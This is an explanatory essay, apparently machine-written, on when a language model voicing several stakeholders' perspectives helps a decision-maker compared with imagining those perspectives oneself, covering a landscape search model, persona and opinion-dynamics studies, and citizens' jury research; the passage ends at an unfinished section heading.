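# Synthetic and imagined deliberation: when does it help to have a language model voice other perspectives?

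## Two ways to consult people who are not in the room

In synthetic deliberation, a language model plays several people with a stake in a hard decision and writes out the argument between them for the decision-maker to read. Park, Maciejovsky and Puranam (2025) proposed the method in *Thinking with Many Minds* and contrasted it with what they call imagined deliberation, the much older habit of imagining for oneself what the same people would say and reply. In both methods, the decision-maker considers what absent people might say without asking them.

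Some company directors already work this way. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes executives who rehearse difficult board discussions with digital replicas of their colleagues, a chief executive who has AI play an activist investor, and a director at an acquisitive company who asks it to argue against every deal. The replicas come up in an interview with the head of Diligent, a firm that sells software to boards. The article doesn't establish how common the practice is or how well it works.

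### One investment, three executives

A firm is considering an investment in green technology that should cut its carbon emissions far below the legal limit. Three executives have thought about it separately. The finance director accepts that the cuts would be large, but thinks that the money could earn much more elsewhere and that shareholder value comes first. The sustainability director accepts both the cuts and the poor returns, but believes the firm has a moral duty to limit the damage it does, whatever the law requires. The chief engineer favours environmental projects in principle but doubts that this one works, because test results are inconsistent, there are no data from large-scale use, and the projections leave out maintenance problems and operating constraints.

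The case comes from Park and colleagues, who call the three A, B and C. They adapted it from an experiment in *Decoding cultural conflicts* (Koçak, Puranam and Yegin, 2023), in which two managers disagree about a similar technology. Suppose the chief executive has to decide tonight and can't reach any of the three. The chief executive is the decision-maker, the one person who must choose and who consults other perspectives to choose well.

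The first way is to imagine their views, which psychologists call perspective-taking. (Asking people for their views is perspective-getting.) The chief executive pictures the finance director's case, then the sustainability director's, then the engineer's, and counts two against the investment and one for it. Imagining how the three would answer each other is harder but more useful, because it shows that the two opponents have little in common. A successful pilot plant would satisfy the engineer but not the finance director, while a subsidy that raised the return would satisfy the finance director but not the engineer. The engineer's doubt also matters to the sustainability director, since a duty to cut emissions is no reason to buy equipment that fails to cut them. To work this out alone, the chief executive has to keep the engineer's doubt fixed in mind while composing a reply to it, then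 set it aside when returning to the finance director, who never shared it. Park and colleagues think people do this badly, and worse with every voice they add.

The second way is to have a language model play all the parts. Park and colleagues publish the prompt they used, which describes the three positions in a paragraph and asks for a deliberation among the executives. The prompt also sets how willing they are to adjust their positions, on a scale from 0, where nobody moves towards a colleague's proposal, to 1, where they adopt it completely. They ran it on a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed, and published sample transcripts for 0, 0.5 and 1. A chief executive with the same tool would read the transcript, and might then change the number and run it again, or add a maintenance manager to see what happens to the engineer's objection.

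In that demonstration, the instruction already contains each of the three executives' positions and reasons, including the maintenance problems, so the model only has to write the exchange. A chief executive who did not know that the engineer was worried about maintenance could only ask the model to play a chief engineer who has doubts, and the model would have to come up with that concern. This is much harder, and success at writing the exchange is weak evidence that the model can identify concerns it has not been given.

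### What plays the parts

Developers first train a language model to predict how text continues, using an enormous collection of documents. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain why such a model can play characters. Much of what people write is about people who want things and disagree, so a good continuation of a forum quarrel or a short story depends on who believes what. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job without knowing that he wants it too. A plausible next sentence has to reflect both his ambition and her ignorance. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author or actor who can portray a vast range of characters. Further training makes one character the default, the helpful assistant that most users meet.

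When a user tells a language model to play a finance director, the model takes on another of the characters it can play, called a persona. Users commonly assign a persona with a sentence that begins "You are" and continues with an occupation, a demographic description or a set of values. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found this format in wide use when they reviewed 63 studies of synthetic personas in *Whose Personae?*.

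A language model develops a persona as it writes, rather than retrieving a stored copy of someone. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares this to improvised theatre, with the model starting from a range of possible characters that narrows as the text grows. Because chance affects each step, the same instruction run twice can produce two rather different finance directors. A chief executive who reads one transcript has therefore seen only one of many possible versions.

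Park and colleagues allow two set-ups. In one, a single model writes all three parts in a continuous text. In the other, each executive gets a separate instance, which is an independent run with its own instructions and record of the conversation, and the instances exchange messages. The set-ups differ in what each voice can draw on. When one model writes everything, the engineer's doubts are already in the text when it composes the finance director's opening statement. The published demonstration works this way, with a single instruction containing all three executives' views even though they supposedly reached them "independently and privately". Separate instances keep the information apart by design, but the voices are still not fully independent, because instances of one model share its training and any errors that came with it.

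### Three things that "help" can mean

Whether either method helps depends on what the chief executive lacks. The chief executive may need an accurate estimate of how many tonnes of carbon the equipment would save, or how much it would earn. The need may instead be for considerations that nobody has raised, such as the maintenance problems if the engineer had kept quiet about them. Or it may be for a fair hearing for the people the decision affects. They include shareholders, the crew who would run the equipment and anyone living near the plant, and none of them are among the three executives.

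The experiment behind the vignette shows why these differ. Koçak and colleagues separate causal disagreement, about which actions lead to which outcomes, from moral disagreement, about which outcomes are desirable. They use "moral" broadly enough to cover the pursuit of profit. By these definitions, the engineer disagrees causally with both colleagues, while the finance director and the sustainability director disagree morally with each other. A better estimate of the carbon saved could settle the engineer's disagreement but not the directors', because the directors already agree on how much carbon would be saved.

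People seem to grasp this. The researchers described pairs of managers to 475 people online and varied what the managers disagreed about. Relative to pairs who agreed on everything, participants rated pairs in a causal dispute as less likely to reach a joint position by 0.58 points on a five-point scale. The drop was 0.87 points for a moral dispute and 1.68 for one that was both. The difference between causal and moral disputes is not robust, since causal disputes seemed harder to settle in an earlier version with 463 people. The remedies participants proposed in that earlier version are more relevant to the choice of method, because they mentioned research or statistical data only when the dispute was purely causal.

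Yet onlookers also confuse disagreement about what a technology does with disagreement about whether to act. Readers who were told that the managers agreed about the technology's effect on emissions, and differed only over whether the firm had a duty to act, still rated the managers' disagreement about the effect at 3.03 out of 5. Readers told that the managers agreed on both points rated it at 1.55. A chief executive who imagines the finance director's view may make the same mistake and take "it isn't worth the money" to mean "it won't work". The executive might then build a pilot plant to show that the technology works, which would not change the director's mind.

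A fair hearing raises a different difficulty. *Justice After Identity* (2026) grants that personas could ensure neglected arguments are considered, but denies that they can replace participation. It calls representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism", and argues that the people affected must be able to correct how a model represents them and contest the weight it gives their interests. This is an argument about what people are owed, so no experiment could settle it. A good persona partly meets the need if a hearing only requires somebody to weigh the maintenance crew's arguments, but even the most lifelike persona doesn't let the crew object for themselves, if they are entitled to do so. The same is true when the chief executive imagines the crew's views, so the objection favours perspective-getting over both methods without favouring either of the two.

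### Predicting people and finding arguments

Researchers put personas to two uses that look alike on the screen. The first is population simulation, which means predicting what a real group thinks or would conclude. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026), for example, distinguishes between personas compiled from one user's detailed data and personas that stand for a whole segment of the public, and tests whether either kind reproduces real people's privacy choices. Direct measurement of those people remains the gold standard, and a persona is good to the extent that it matches. Representativeness is therefore crucial, but Batzner and colleagues found that only 35% of the studies in their review discussed it. Of the studies they reviewed, 43% aimed at an undifferentiated general population and 8% (five studies) at occupational groups. A finance director belongs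 to an occupational group, so most of that research concerns personas rather different from the ones in the vignette.

The second use is argument surfacing, which means finding considerations the decision-maker would otherwise have missed. A persona is good for this if it raises a point that is new to the decision-maker, is relevant, and holds up when someone checks it. It matters much less whether any actual engineer would have raised the point.

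The same output can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. *Synthetic Founders* (2025) compares the themes that human founders of start-ups raised with those that personas of founders raised. Some themes came up in both groups, but only the humans raised others, such as the value of early customers as advocates for the product. The personas also raised themes that the humans did not, including a warning that markets with a history of failures may resist new offerings. That warning is an error if the goal is to predict what founders think. For someone about to launch a product, it may be the most useful line in the transcript or it may be plausible padding, and knowing how closely the personas resemble real founders will not help them tell which. The personas' failure to mention early customers as advocates counts against them on both tests.

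Park and colleagues present synthetic deliberation as a way to surface arguments and widen the decision-maker's thinking, "rather than predicting specific outcomes or replicating real-world scenarios". But their central assumption concerns the arguments that a person with a given perspective is *likely* to make, which is a loose prediction. The executives who rehearse with replicas of their colleagues need accurate predictions as well as good arguments, because practicing against an objection the real colleague never raises may sharpen their case but prepares them poorly for the meeting.

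### The comparison that matters

When the chief executive can't reach the three executives tonight, the model's personas should be compared with what the chief executive could imagine alone, not with the executives themselves. A busy chief executive has blind spots, gets tired, and may already half know which answer they want. A model can misrepresent the engineer and still help more than imagination would, or write a fluent, believable engineer and help less. A fair test would give both methods the same briefing and the same amount of time, and would specify beforehand which kind of help it was measuring. If the chief executive can phone the engineer, both methods should be compared with the call.

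Some people favour using a language model, arguing that it can keep many voices distinct when a person cannot. Others favour imagining the perspectives oneself, and others favour asking the people concerned. They disagree about how faithfully a model represents a perspective, and how faithful it must be to be worth consulting. They also disagree about whether a conversation between separate voices adds anything to a plain request for the main objections. Finally, they disagree about the decision-maker, who chooses which voices to include, reads what they produce, and can ignore it.

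## The case for letting a model play the perspectives

A decision-maker who consults several perspectives has to keep them separate, working out what each person would argue on their own terms, and also integrate them into one judgment or plan. Park and colleagues, who call the separation "compartmentalization", argue that each task interferes with the other when one mind has to do both.

When the chief executive with three absent colleagues weighs the engineer's doubts against the sustainability director's sense of duty, the chief executive can easily start to imagine an engineer who has already half accepted the director's reply. Keeping the engineer's view intact means putting off the comparison that the decision depends on. Park and colleagues describe two mistakes. Some people anchor on their own view and leave out whatever conflicts with it. Others stretch a familiar perspective to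 cover an unfamiliar one and lose what was distinctive about the unfamiliar one.

Limited memory makes both jobs harder. Park and colleagues cite *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), in which the psychologist Nelson Cowan argued that people can hold only about four items in mind at once. Three executives with one position and one reason each already make six items, and every reply adds more, although a manager who knows them well may remember each position and its reason as one item. Over a long deliberation, tiredness and forgetting blur the voices together, which Park and colleagues call perspective collapse.

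A language model puts the voices in writing, so the decision-maker can compare them without having to keep them all in mind. This can help even if the chief executive understands the engineer better than the model does. The chief executive may imagine any one colleague very well for five minutes but do badly with all three for an hour. A model that is mediocre at voicing each colleague, but no worse at three than at one, could then be the better tool.

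### Deliberation as a search for the best plan

In the January 2025 version of their paper, revised that September, Park and colleagues turn this argument into a formal model. They adapt it from *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004), which treats problem-solving as a search across a landscape. Each position x is a possible plan, and its height is how good that plan is. Park and colleagues replace Hong and Page's group of problem-solvers with several voices that one decision-maker consults.

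The height is the true payoff, Π(x), which represents the overall welfare that plan x would produce. In the model, it is also the decision-maker's own payoff. Because the parts of a plan interact, a small change can make it much better or much worse. The landscape can therefore have several peaks, which are plans that no small change would improve, and most of them are not the best plan overall.

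None of the voices sees the true payoff. Voice i sees a perceived payoff instead:

πᵢ(x) = Π(x) + βᵢ(x) + noise

The term βᵢ(x) is the systematic slant in that voice's perspective, meaning how far it overrates or underrates plan x. The noise is random error in judging, which Park and colleagues leave out of the rest of the analysis. They attribute the slant to the same moral and causal disagreements seen in the experiment behind the green-technology vignette.

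Because one term covers both, and Π(x) is defined as the true payoff, anyone whose values differ from those in Π(x) is wrong by β in this model. The sustainability director, who accepts every fact about the investment and thinks the firm has a duty to make it, would reject that description. The model fits best when everyone wants roughly the same thing and sees different parts of the problem.

Deliberation then runs for up to T rounds. At the start of each round, one voice, picked at random, looks at the plans close to its current position and proposes the one it thinks best. This is local search: the voice considers small changes to its own plan and never surveys the whole landscape. The other voices compare the proposal with the best plan they can find near their own positions. A voice that does not prefer the proposal carries on with its own local search. A voice that does prefer it moves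 towards it:

new position = (1 − α) × old position + α × proposal

The influence parameter α is the willingness to adjust, which the demonstration prompt sets between 0 and 1. It can differ from pair to pair, since an engineer may defer to another engineer's proposal and discount an accountant's.

The rounds end when the voices agree or time runs out, and a final step, aggregation, combines their positions into a decision. Park and colleagues deliberately leave the aggregation method open, so the decision-maker could average the positions, pick one, or add a view of their own.

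### Two voices on an invented landscape

In an invented example, a firm is choosing among eleven plant sizes, numbered from 0 (smallest) to 10 (largest). A medium-sized plant does worst because it needs a second building and doesn't fill it.

| Plan | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

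The payoffs have two peaks, a modest one at plan 2 and the highest at plan 8. Voice A starts at plan 1 and voice B at plan 6. Both judge payoffs correctly for now, but each can see only one step to either side.

Voice A speaks first and proposes plan 2, which scores 7. The best plan B can reach from its own position is plan 7, which scores 6, so with α = 1, B moves straight to plan 2. The plans neighbouring plan 2 all score lower, so both voices stay there and neither finds plan 8. Park and colleagues call this premature convergence.

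With α = 0, A settles on plan 2 while B climbs from 6 to 7 and then to 8. The best plan is now one of the two proposals, but the decision-maker can still lose it by averaging them. The average is plan 5, which has a value of 1, the lowest of any plan. Park and colleagues warn of this danger when proposals are far apart. The decision-maker has to choose one of the two plans instead.

(Read literally, the equation would have B stand still in any round where it hears a proposal it prefers and α is 0. B would start climbing only when its own turn to speak came. Park and colleagues describe the voices as searching independently at this setting, so the delay is probably an accident of notation.)

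A value in the middle does no better here, although Park and colleagues think neither extreme is desirable. With α = 0.5, B moves halfway from plan 6 to plan 2 and lands on plan 4, which scores lower than plan 6. Improving from there leads to plan 2, so the voices miss plan 8 again. Moving part of the way towards a proposal is a form of averaging, and it carries the same risk as averaging at the end.

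The order of speaking matters too. If B goes first, it proposes plan 7. A ignores this because plan 2 is better and within its reach. B then moves on to plan 8 and proposes it. If α is 1, A switches to plan 8, so both voices agree on the best plan and there is nothing to aggregate. Full influence did harm in the earlier case because B heard a decent proposal before it had finished searching. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* cites similar findings from earlier studies of human problem-solvers, in which groups can do better with fewer connections between members, especially on complex tasks.

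B can also be wrong about plan 8 and still find it. From plan 7, which pays 6, B will take the last step as long as it thinks plan 8 is worth more than 6. Plan 8 actually pays 10, so B can undervalue it by anything less than 4. B has to be slightly more accurate if the decision-maker chooses a plan using the voices' own valuations. If B undervalues plan 8 by more than 3 but less than 4, it still finds the plan but rates it below the 7 that A reports for plan 2, so the decision-maker would choose plan 2.

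### Where the language model should have the advantage

Park and colleagues organise their predictions around T, α and k, the number of perspectives. A larger k means more starting points, and so a better chance that one lies on the slope of the best peak. In the invented example, A alone would never have found plan 8. But each additional perspective makes it harder for a person to keep the others distinct, while Park and colleagues expect a language model to keep them well defined however many there are. Their first proposition is therefore that synthetic deliberation does better than imagined deliberation when a problem requires integrating many diverse perspectives.

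In their second proposition, Park and colleagues expect the advantage of synthetic deliberation to grow when the parts of a problem depend heavily on each other and the deliberation has to run for many rounds, because language models don't tire as people do. B needed two steps to reach plan 8, but a rougher landscape with more voices could require dozens. On a landscape with a single peak, one voice climbing steadily would reach the top alone, and Park and colleagues accept that synthetic deliberation may not be worth the computation for simple problems.

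Yet Park and colleagues' own list of limitations weakens this prediction. They warn that the simulated voices may oversimplify complex perspectives, especially when a problem requires a subtle understanding of how its parts depend on one another. According to the second proposition, those are the problems where the method should work especially well. A language model could keep more voices distinct while representing each in less depth, so its advantage depends on which effect is larger. Park and colleagues don't estimate either.

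The third proposition covers problems with many distinct perspectives "with uncertain relative accuracy", where nobody knows which to trust most. Someone deliberating in their head has to decide how far each imagined person should defer to every other, and apply those judgments consistently over many rounds. With a language model, they can set α explicitly, run the deliberation at several values and compare the results, which Park and colleagues call tunability.

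### The reasonable emulation assumption

All of this depends on an assumption that Park and colleagues call reasonable emulation, which is that a language model given a particular perspective can simulate its holder's likely arguments "at least as well as a human can mentally simulate such an agent". The model therefore has to simulate the engineer's arguments at least as well as the chief executive could imagine them, but it doesn't have to match the real engineer.

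They write that this assumption is "sufficient for our results" but "not strictly necessary", because synthetic deliberation can still do better when the language model is somewhat worse than a person at a given perspective. They don't work out how, but a small addition to the invented landscape shows one way it could happen.

Suppose the chief executive can imagine voice B perfectly when thinking only about B, but their own opinion influences B when they imagine several voices at once. B should value plan 8 at 10, while the chief executive values it at 0. If the imagined B's rating ends up halfway between, at 5, B prefers plan 7, which it rates at 6, and stops there. A language model whose B always undervalues plan 8 by 2 imitates B less accurately than the chief executive does when B is the only voice. But the model's B rates plan 8 at 8, so it moves on from plan 7 and proposes plan 8.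 The chief executive then has to let B's argument overcome a settled opinion.

So the claim is coherent. Whether it is true in practice depends on how much people's own opinions distort the voices they imagine, compared with how much a language model misrepresents those voices. Park and colleagues give no figure for either, and they don't say how poor the emulation can be before it stops helping. "Somewhat less effective" could mean a small gap or a large one.

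The assumption is also not sufficient. A language model could simulate each executive as well as a person can and still blend their voices, particularly when it writes all of them in one continuous text. Synthetic deliberation would then lose the separation that was supposed to be its advantage. Good emulation doesn't guarantee that the voices stay separate, or that α works as a control, which the third proposition also requires.

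Another gap between the assumption and the equations is that the assumption is about arguments, while the voices in the formal model make progress by judging which nearby plan is better. A language model might write exactly what an engineer would say about maintenance and still have the simulated engineer prefer a plan that the real one would reject.

### What the equations leave open

Park and colleagues argue for the three propositions in words, without deriving them from the formal model or running a simulation. The propositions would be hard to derive from the model as it stands, because the same equations describe both methods. No term represents fatigue, forgetting or the leaking of one perspective into another, so nothing in the equations makes the person do worse than the language model. The model also leaves the method of aggregation open, so it doesn't determine how good the final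 decision is.

Someone could fill these gaps by programming the voices, adding a term for leakage and testing when each method works best. Researchers on group decisions have done similar work. *Talk isn't Always Cheap*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, uses simulated groups to study when deliberation lets a group outperform its average member or even its best one. It separates influence that comes from perceived expertise from conformity for the sake of approval. The single parameter α combines the two, although deferring to better knowledge is different from giving way to please colleagues.

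Park and colleagues also describe how the mental effort of imagined deliberation grows with the number of perspectives. They say that the effort of simulating the perspectives grows at least linearly, and that the effort of deciding who should defer to whom grows quadratically, because it depends on the number of pairs. Later they say that the capacity needed to simulate the interdependencies among perspectives grows exponentially. These could be three separate demands, so the statements don't strictly contradict each other, but only the first two have an obvious basis in the equations. Going from three voices to ten raises the number of pairs from 3 to 45, a factor of 15, while effort that doubled with each voice would grow by a factor of 128. The difference hardly matters for the three executives in the vignette, but it matters a great deal for a panel of ten, and Park and colleagues offer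 no measurements of people's actual performance that would show which description is right.

Hong and Page's work supports Park and colleagues' model less than it may seem to. Hong and Page's best-known result is often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that the result is trivial and doesn't answer their own question of whether a diverse group of less able people can outperform able people who may themselves be diverse. Park and colleagues borrow the landscape and the local search rather than the theorem, so the criticism doesn't undermine the argument about A and B. But they can't use the theorem as a general guarantee that an additional voice is worth more than a better one.

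The only direct evidence in the January version is the green-technology demonstration. Nobody imagined the same deliberation for comparison or judged whether the transcripts led to a better decision. Park and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Chiang and colleagues, in which groups decided more accurately when a language model played devil's advocate. That is encouraging, but the groups were checking an AI system's recommendation with one objector, so the experiment doesn't show how one person would fare with a model voicing several stakeholders.

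### Typing a number into a prompt

Tunability is the easiest part of the case to check, because researchers have since studied how language-model agents respond to one another. In the demonstration, α is only a number in the prompt. The language model writes a conversation that seems to fit "0.5", and no program calculates a new position from that number.

Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) write in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* that when agents revise their opinions simply by continuing the conversation, an agent's openness to persuasion "can neither be specified nor verified". A transcript doesn't show why an agent's position seems to have changed, either. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Belief Engine* that an agent may sound more moderate because it accepted the evidence, or because it drifted out of its role, echoed its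 partner or fell back on a bias of the underlying model.

Two experiments show how much opinion movement can vary when nobody controls it. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five identical agents discuss what kind of person a fictional Noah is. The agents started with opinions from strongly negative to strongly positive and talked for 20 rounds. The researchers then estimated susceptibility, the weight an agent gave to the group's current opinions as opposed to its own initial one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages ran from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large, so the agents kept very little of their initial opinions. However, the models are old, and the prompt told agents to combine other people's messages with their own opinions, which probably raised the figures.

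Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found nearly the opposite with newer models. Committees of two or three agents debated 50 questions from an international opinion survey. Qian told them to be friendly, neutral or hostile in each turn, and recorded how much they said they agreed and which answer they chose. Agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies, depending on the committee, and in only 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. But they ended with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

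Tone isn't α, so Qian's experiment doesn't directly test the instruction that Park and colleagues used, but it suggests how such an instruction could mislead. A chief executive who raises α from 0 to 0.5 may get executives who sound more accommodating but have conceded nothing. Or, if the agents are like those He and colleagues studied, the executives may be ones who would have given way at almost any setting. Much of the difference may arise because the agents in the Noah study had assigned opinions about an invented person, while Qian's agents gave their own answers to real questions. The executives in the vignette have assigned opinions about a realistic problem, so we can't be sure from either study what they would do.

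It is possible to control how readily an agent changes its opinion, but it takes more than a prompt. Akbar and colleagues store each agent's opinion as a number outside the language model. One component scores the messages the agent receives, a formula updates the opinion, and the language model then writes what an agent with that opinion would say. The core of the formula has the same form as the equation for α, with the new opinion a weighted blend of the old one and the evidence just received. The researchers set agents to seven levels of stubbornness, then estimated those levels from how opinions moved in the resulting conversations. The estimates were in the correct order on all four models they tested, although the agents changed their opinions somewhat more readily than intended. Yang and colleagues built a similar system with two controls, one for how strongly new evidence counts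 and one for how firmly an agent holds its initial view. Both gave stable control over how opinions moved.

The same work also found a danger of high influence that the landscape model doesn't capture. When Akbar and colleagues made all 20 agents very easy to influence, the agents reached a consensus, as theory predicts. On a scale from 0 to 1, they should have ended near their initial average of 0.50. They did with GPT-5.4, and they ended at 0.44 with GPT-5.4-mini, but they ended at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama-4-Scout. Each language model slightly distorted the opinions it passed on, and agents that believed whatever they heard accumulated the distortions. In the formal model, α = 1 can trap everyone on a mediocre plan that one of them proposed, but in a real system it can also move them to a position that none of their arguments supports.

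Neither system would fit the chief executive's problem well, because both experiments measure support for or opposition to a single proposition. Yang and colleagues note that two agents can have the same score for different reasons. The finance director and the engineer both oppose the investment, so they would look alike on such a scale.

### Leaving the integration to the person

Park and colleagues single out the case α = 0, in which the language model only voices the perspectives, each searching separately, and the decision-maker does all the integrating. The decision-maker has to judge how much to trust each voice, but nobody has to decide how far one voice should defer to another, such as the finance director to the engineer. The number of judgments therefore grows in proportion to the number of voices rather than the number of pairs.

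This version of the method needs the fewest assumptions and is the only setting that a user can enforce without special software. If each voice runs as a separate instance and never sees what the others wrote, it can't move towards their proposals, whatever the language model's tendencies. Typing "0" into the prompt for a single shared transcript doesn't guarantee this, because every position is still in the model's context. Each separate instance still has to play its part well enough.

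The setting also makes the comparison with imagination fairer. A person can work through the perspectives one at a time, write down what each would propose and postpone any exchange between them. The work of imagined deliberation then no longer grows quadratically with the number of perspectives either, and writing the proposals down leaves much less to remember. The language model's remaining advantage is that it can produce each voice without the decision-maker's own view influencing it, for as many voices as the decision-maker is willing to read.

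Voices that don't hear each other lose whatever they would have gained from the exchange. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that exchange brings gains beyond those of aggregation when the language models come from different families, which is some reason to want α above 0. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared people who worked alone, with the best solution selected afterwards, against people who each built on the previous person's solution. In simulations and experiments, the better method depended on how complex the problem was and on an aspect of the solvers' skill.

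Their independent solvers resemble the voices at α = 0, except that the procedure picked out the best solution for them. The chief executive has to work out without that help whether plan 2 or plan 8 is worth more, when each comes with a persuasive case.

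## The case for imagining the perspectives yourself

A chief executive who reads three separate cases written by a language model still has to choose between them. The argument for imagined deliberation is that the chief executive can also imagine the cases, and that something is lost when a model writes them instead.

Imagining the perspectives yourself also has practical advantages. It is free and leaves no transcript, which matters if a chief executive is thinking critically about the finance director. It also works in the middle of a meeting, when a board member raises an unexpected objection and the chief executive has ten seconds to think what the engineer would say.

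It can also draw on knowledge of particular people. After ten years of working together, the chief executive may remember that the engineer was gloomy about the last two projects and right about one of them, or that "I'd want more data" is how this engineer says no. A language model knows none of this unless somebody types it in, and much of it is hard to put into words or unwise to put into a prompt. If the chief executive has to describe the engineer in the prompt, the model's engineer starts out as the chief executive's engineer, with general knowledge about engineers added. (Whether people who know each other well imagine each other accurately is a separate question.)

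Imagining the perspectives yourself may also help you defend your conclusions later. Someone who has worked out why the sustainability director would refuse to wait can explain the reason to the board, adapt it when a board member objects, and notice when a new fact undermines it. A person who only skimmed that reason in a transcript may remember just the conclusion. This is plausible, but the main experiments on imagined perspectives measure how accurate people's answers are, not how well people can defend them.

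Imagination can also take forms other than argument. The philosopher John Dewey described moral deliberation as rehearsing competing lines of action in imagination. As Ralston (2010) notes in *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation*, Dewey thought that some people deliberate by dialogue while others visualise. The chief executive might picture a technician trying to reach a clogged filter in January, and discover the maintenance problem without imagining what anyone would say about it.

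### Deliberation within

In *Democratic Deliberation Within* (2000), the political philosopher Robert Goodin made the best-known case for imagining other people's perspectives yourself. Many theorists of democracy want citizens to decide things by exchanging reasons, but Goodin started from the problem that millions of people can't hold a conversation. One common remedy is to let a small sample deliberate for everyone else, and another is to limit how much of the public's discussion has to reach the formal institutions. According to Ralston, Goodin rejected the first because nobody can guarantee that the sample would reach the same conclusion as the whole population, and the second because it gives "everyone a voice but no one a hearing".

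Goodin proposed that citizens carry on much of the debate in their own heads, weighing reasons and putting themselves in other people's places. In *Reflective Democracy* (2003), Goodin suggests that they imagine how people they know about, from conversation or reading, would each respond to a proposal. This can include people who could never attend a meeting because they live far away or haven't been born yet, such as some of those who will live beside the plant in fifty years.

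Goodin also thought imagination has an advantage over conversation, in which people have to take turns. Drawing on Herbert Simon's work on human attention, he argued that a mind can consider several perspectives in parallel, "five more" at once by his count. Park and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from Cowan's similar figure of about four items. The disagreement is about whether a familiar colleague counts as one item or several, and neither figure settles this because neither is a count of imagined colleagues.

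Goodin wanted internal deliberation to complement discussion, not replace it. *Sortition and the need for Internal Deliberation* (2015), a draft conference paper on the website Equality by Lot, goes further and suggests, "to put it bluntly, that talking is bad and imagining is good". Goodin also held that internal deliberation depends on how well informed the imagination is. Someone who has never heard or read anything about maintenance crews has very little basis for imagining one.

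### Twelve jurors and a road through the rainforest

In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) looked for evidence that reflection matters more than talk even when people do meet. They analysed a citizens' jury, a small group of randomly selected people who study a public question and recommend an answer. The jury considered the Bloomfield Track, a rough 30-kilometre road along the coast of tropical Queensland, where the rainforest meets a coral reef. Environmental groups wanted the road closed, partly because soil washing off it might harm the reef. People in the remote communities to the north saw the road as their link to the outside world.

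Niemeyer and Blamey (2005) describe the proceedings in *Deliberation in the Wilderness*. Twelve jurors met for four days. On the first day they inspected the road. On the second and third they heard and questioned witnesses, including an engineer, specialists on the rainforest and the reef, a tour operators' representative, two mayors and a lecturer in Aboriginal studies. They spent the fourth day discussing the evidence and writing their report. They completed surveys at the start and at the end of the third and fourth days.

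The jurors changed their minds a great deal. The twelve of them ranked five options, from surfacing the road with bitumen to closing it. Seven ranked closure last when they arrived, and seven ranked it first by the end. The other five recommended keeping the road open, with strict management and no upgrade.

The middle survey shows that most of the change came before formal discussion on the fourth day. By then, jurors who had worried about the reef were much less worried, and so were those who had thought the road vital for tourism and access. On the fourth day, jurors' views changed by a similar amount on only one statement, that they would be worse off whatever the decision. Goodin and Niemeyer concluded that seeing the site, concentrating on the issue and listening to experts "did all the work in changing jurors' attitudes". The first phase was three times as long as the second, but they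 argued that this couldn't explain the result, because the changes were not in proportion to the time spent.

If Goodin and Niemeyer are right, a decision-maker working alone with a good briefing could get most of the benefit of a deliberation. They also thought it mattered that the jurors expected to justify their views to one another later. The chief executive, who has to face three colleagues in the morning, has a similar incentive to think the matter through.

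Landemore and Mercier (2012) object in *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within* that during the first three days the jurors questioned witnesses and talked to one another, both formally and over lunch, and that nobody documented what they said. The timetable does include four hours of jury sessions before the middle survey, and jurors had up to 20 minutes to confer before questioning witnesses. The surveys therefore compare a final day of formal discussion with three days of evidence, reflection and talk, so they can't show how much the reflection contributed.

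It is also unclear how much of that reflection consisted of imagining other people. Niemeyer and Blamey trace part of the change to an unplanned stop on the first day. The jurors' bus was running late and had to turn back at the steepest part of the road, where they got out and stood in the forest. One juror reported learning little new, but said the visit prompted thoughts about the area's international significance, which made local access seem a poor reason to compromise the area. That supports Goodin's view that people can change their minds by thinking harder about what they already know. But this juror was thinking about a place, and when the jurors considered the local communities, they had heard from some of their representatives in person.

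A later study, *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021), separated reflection from evidence more cleanly. It used three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland, with 47 jurors in all. Each jury heard evidence on one Saturday, went home for two or three weeks, and came back for a day of discussion. Jurors completed questionnaires before and after the break, so the researchers could measure how their views changed during it. On a scale of support for wind power from −12 to 12, the average fell by 3.11 points on the day of evidence, 0.02 during the break and 0.81 on the day of discussion. The other two scales, on local wind farms and on planning, show much the same pattern.

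So the evidence changed the jurors' opinions and the weeks of quiet reflection hardly did, even though the jurors had a handbook to read and received written answers from the witnesses. Averages can hide individuals moving in opposite directions, and one of the three juries did shift noticeably on planning during the break. People may also do most of their reflecting while they hear the evidence, which would leave little to do at home. Still, information explains the result at least as well as imagination does. Thompson and colleagues also describe a 2011 Irish project in which a control group received the same information packs as the participants but didn't deliberate together. The control group changed its opinions less, which suggests that discussion had an effect beyond that of the information.

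All of these studies measure how far opinions moved, which doesn't show whether the new opinions were better. Landemore and Mercier doubt that solitary reflection usually improves them. They theorize that human reasoning evolved to persuade other people and to judge their arguments. Because of confirmation bias, someone reasoning alone tends to find support for what they already believe, and has nobody to point out flaws in their reasoning. Landemore and Mercier accept that one person can argue both sides internally, but think it takes unusual discipline. Without it, the chief executive may imagine an engineer who is easier to persuade than a real one.

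### A second opinion from the same head

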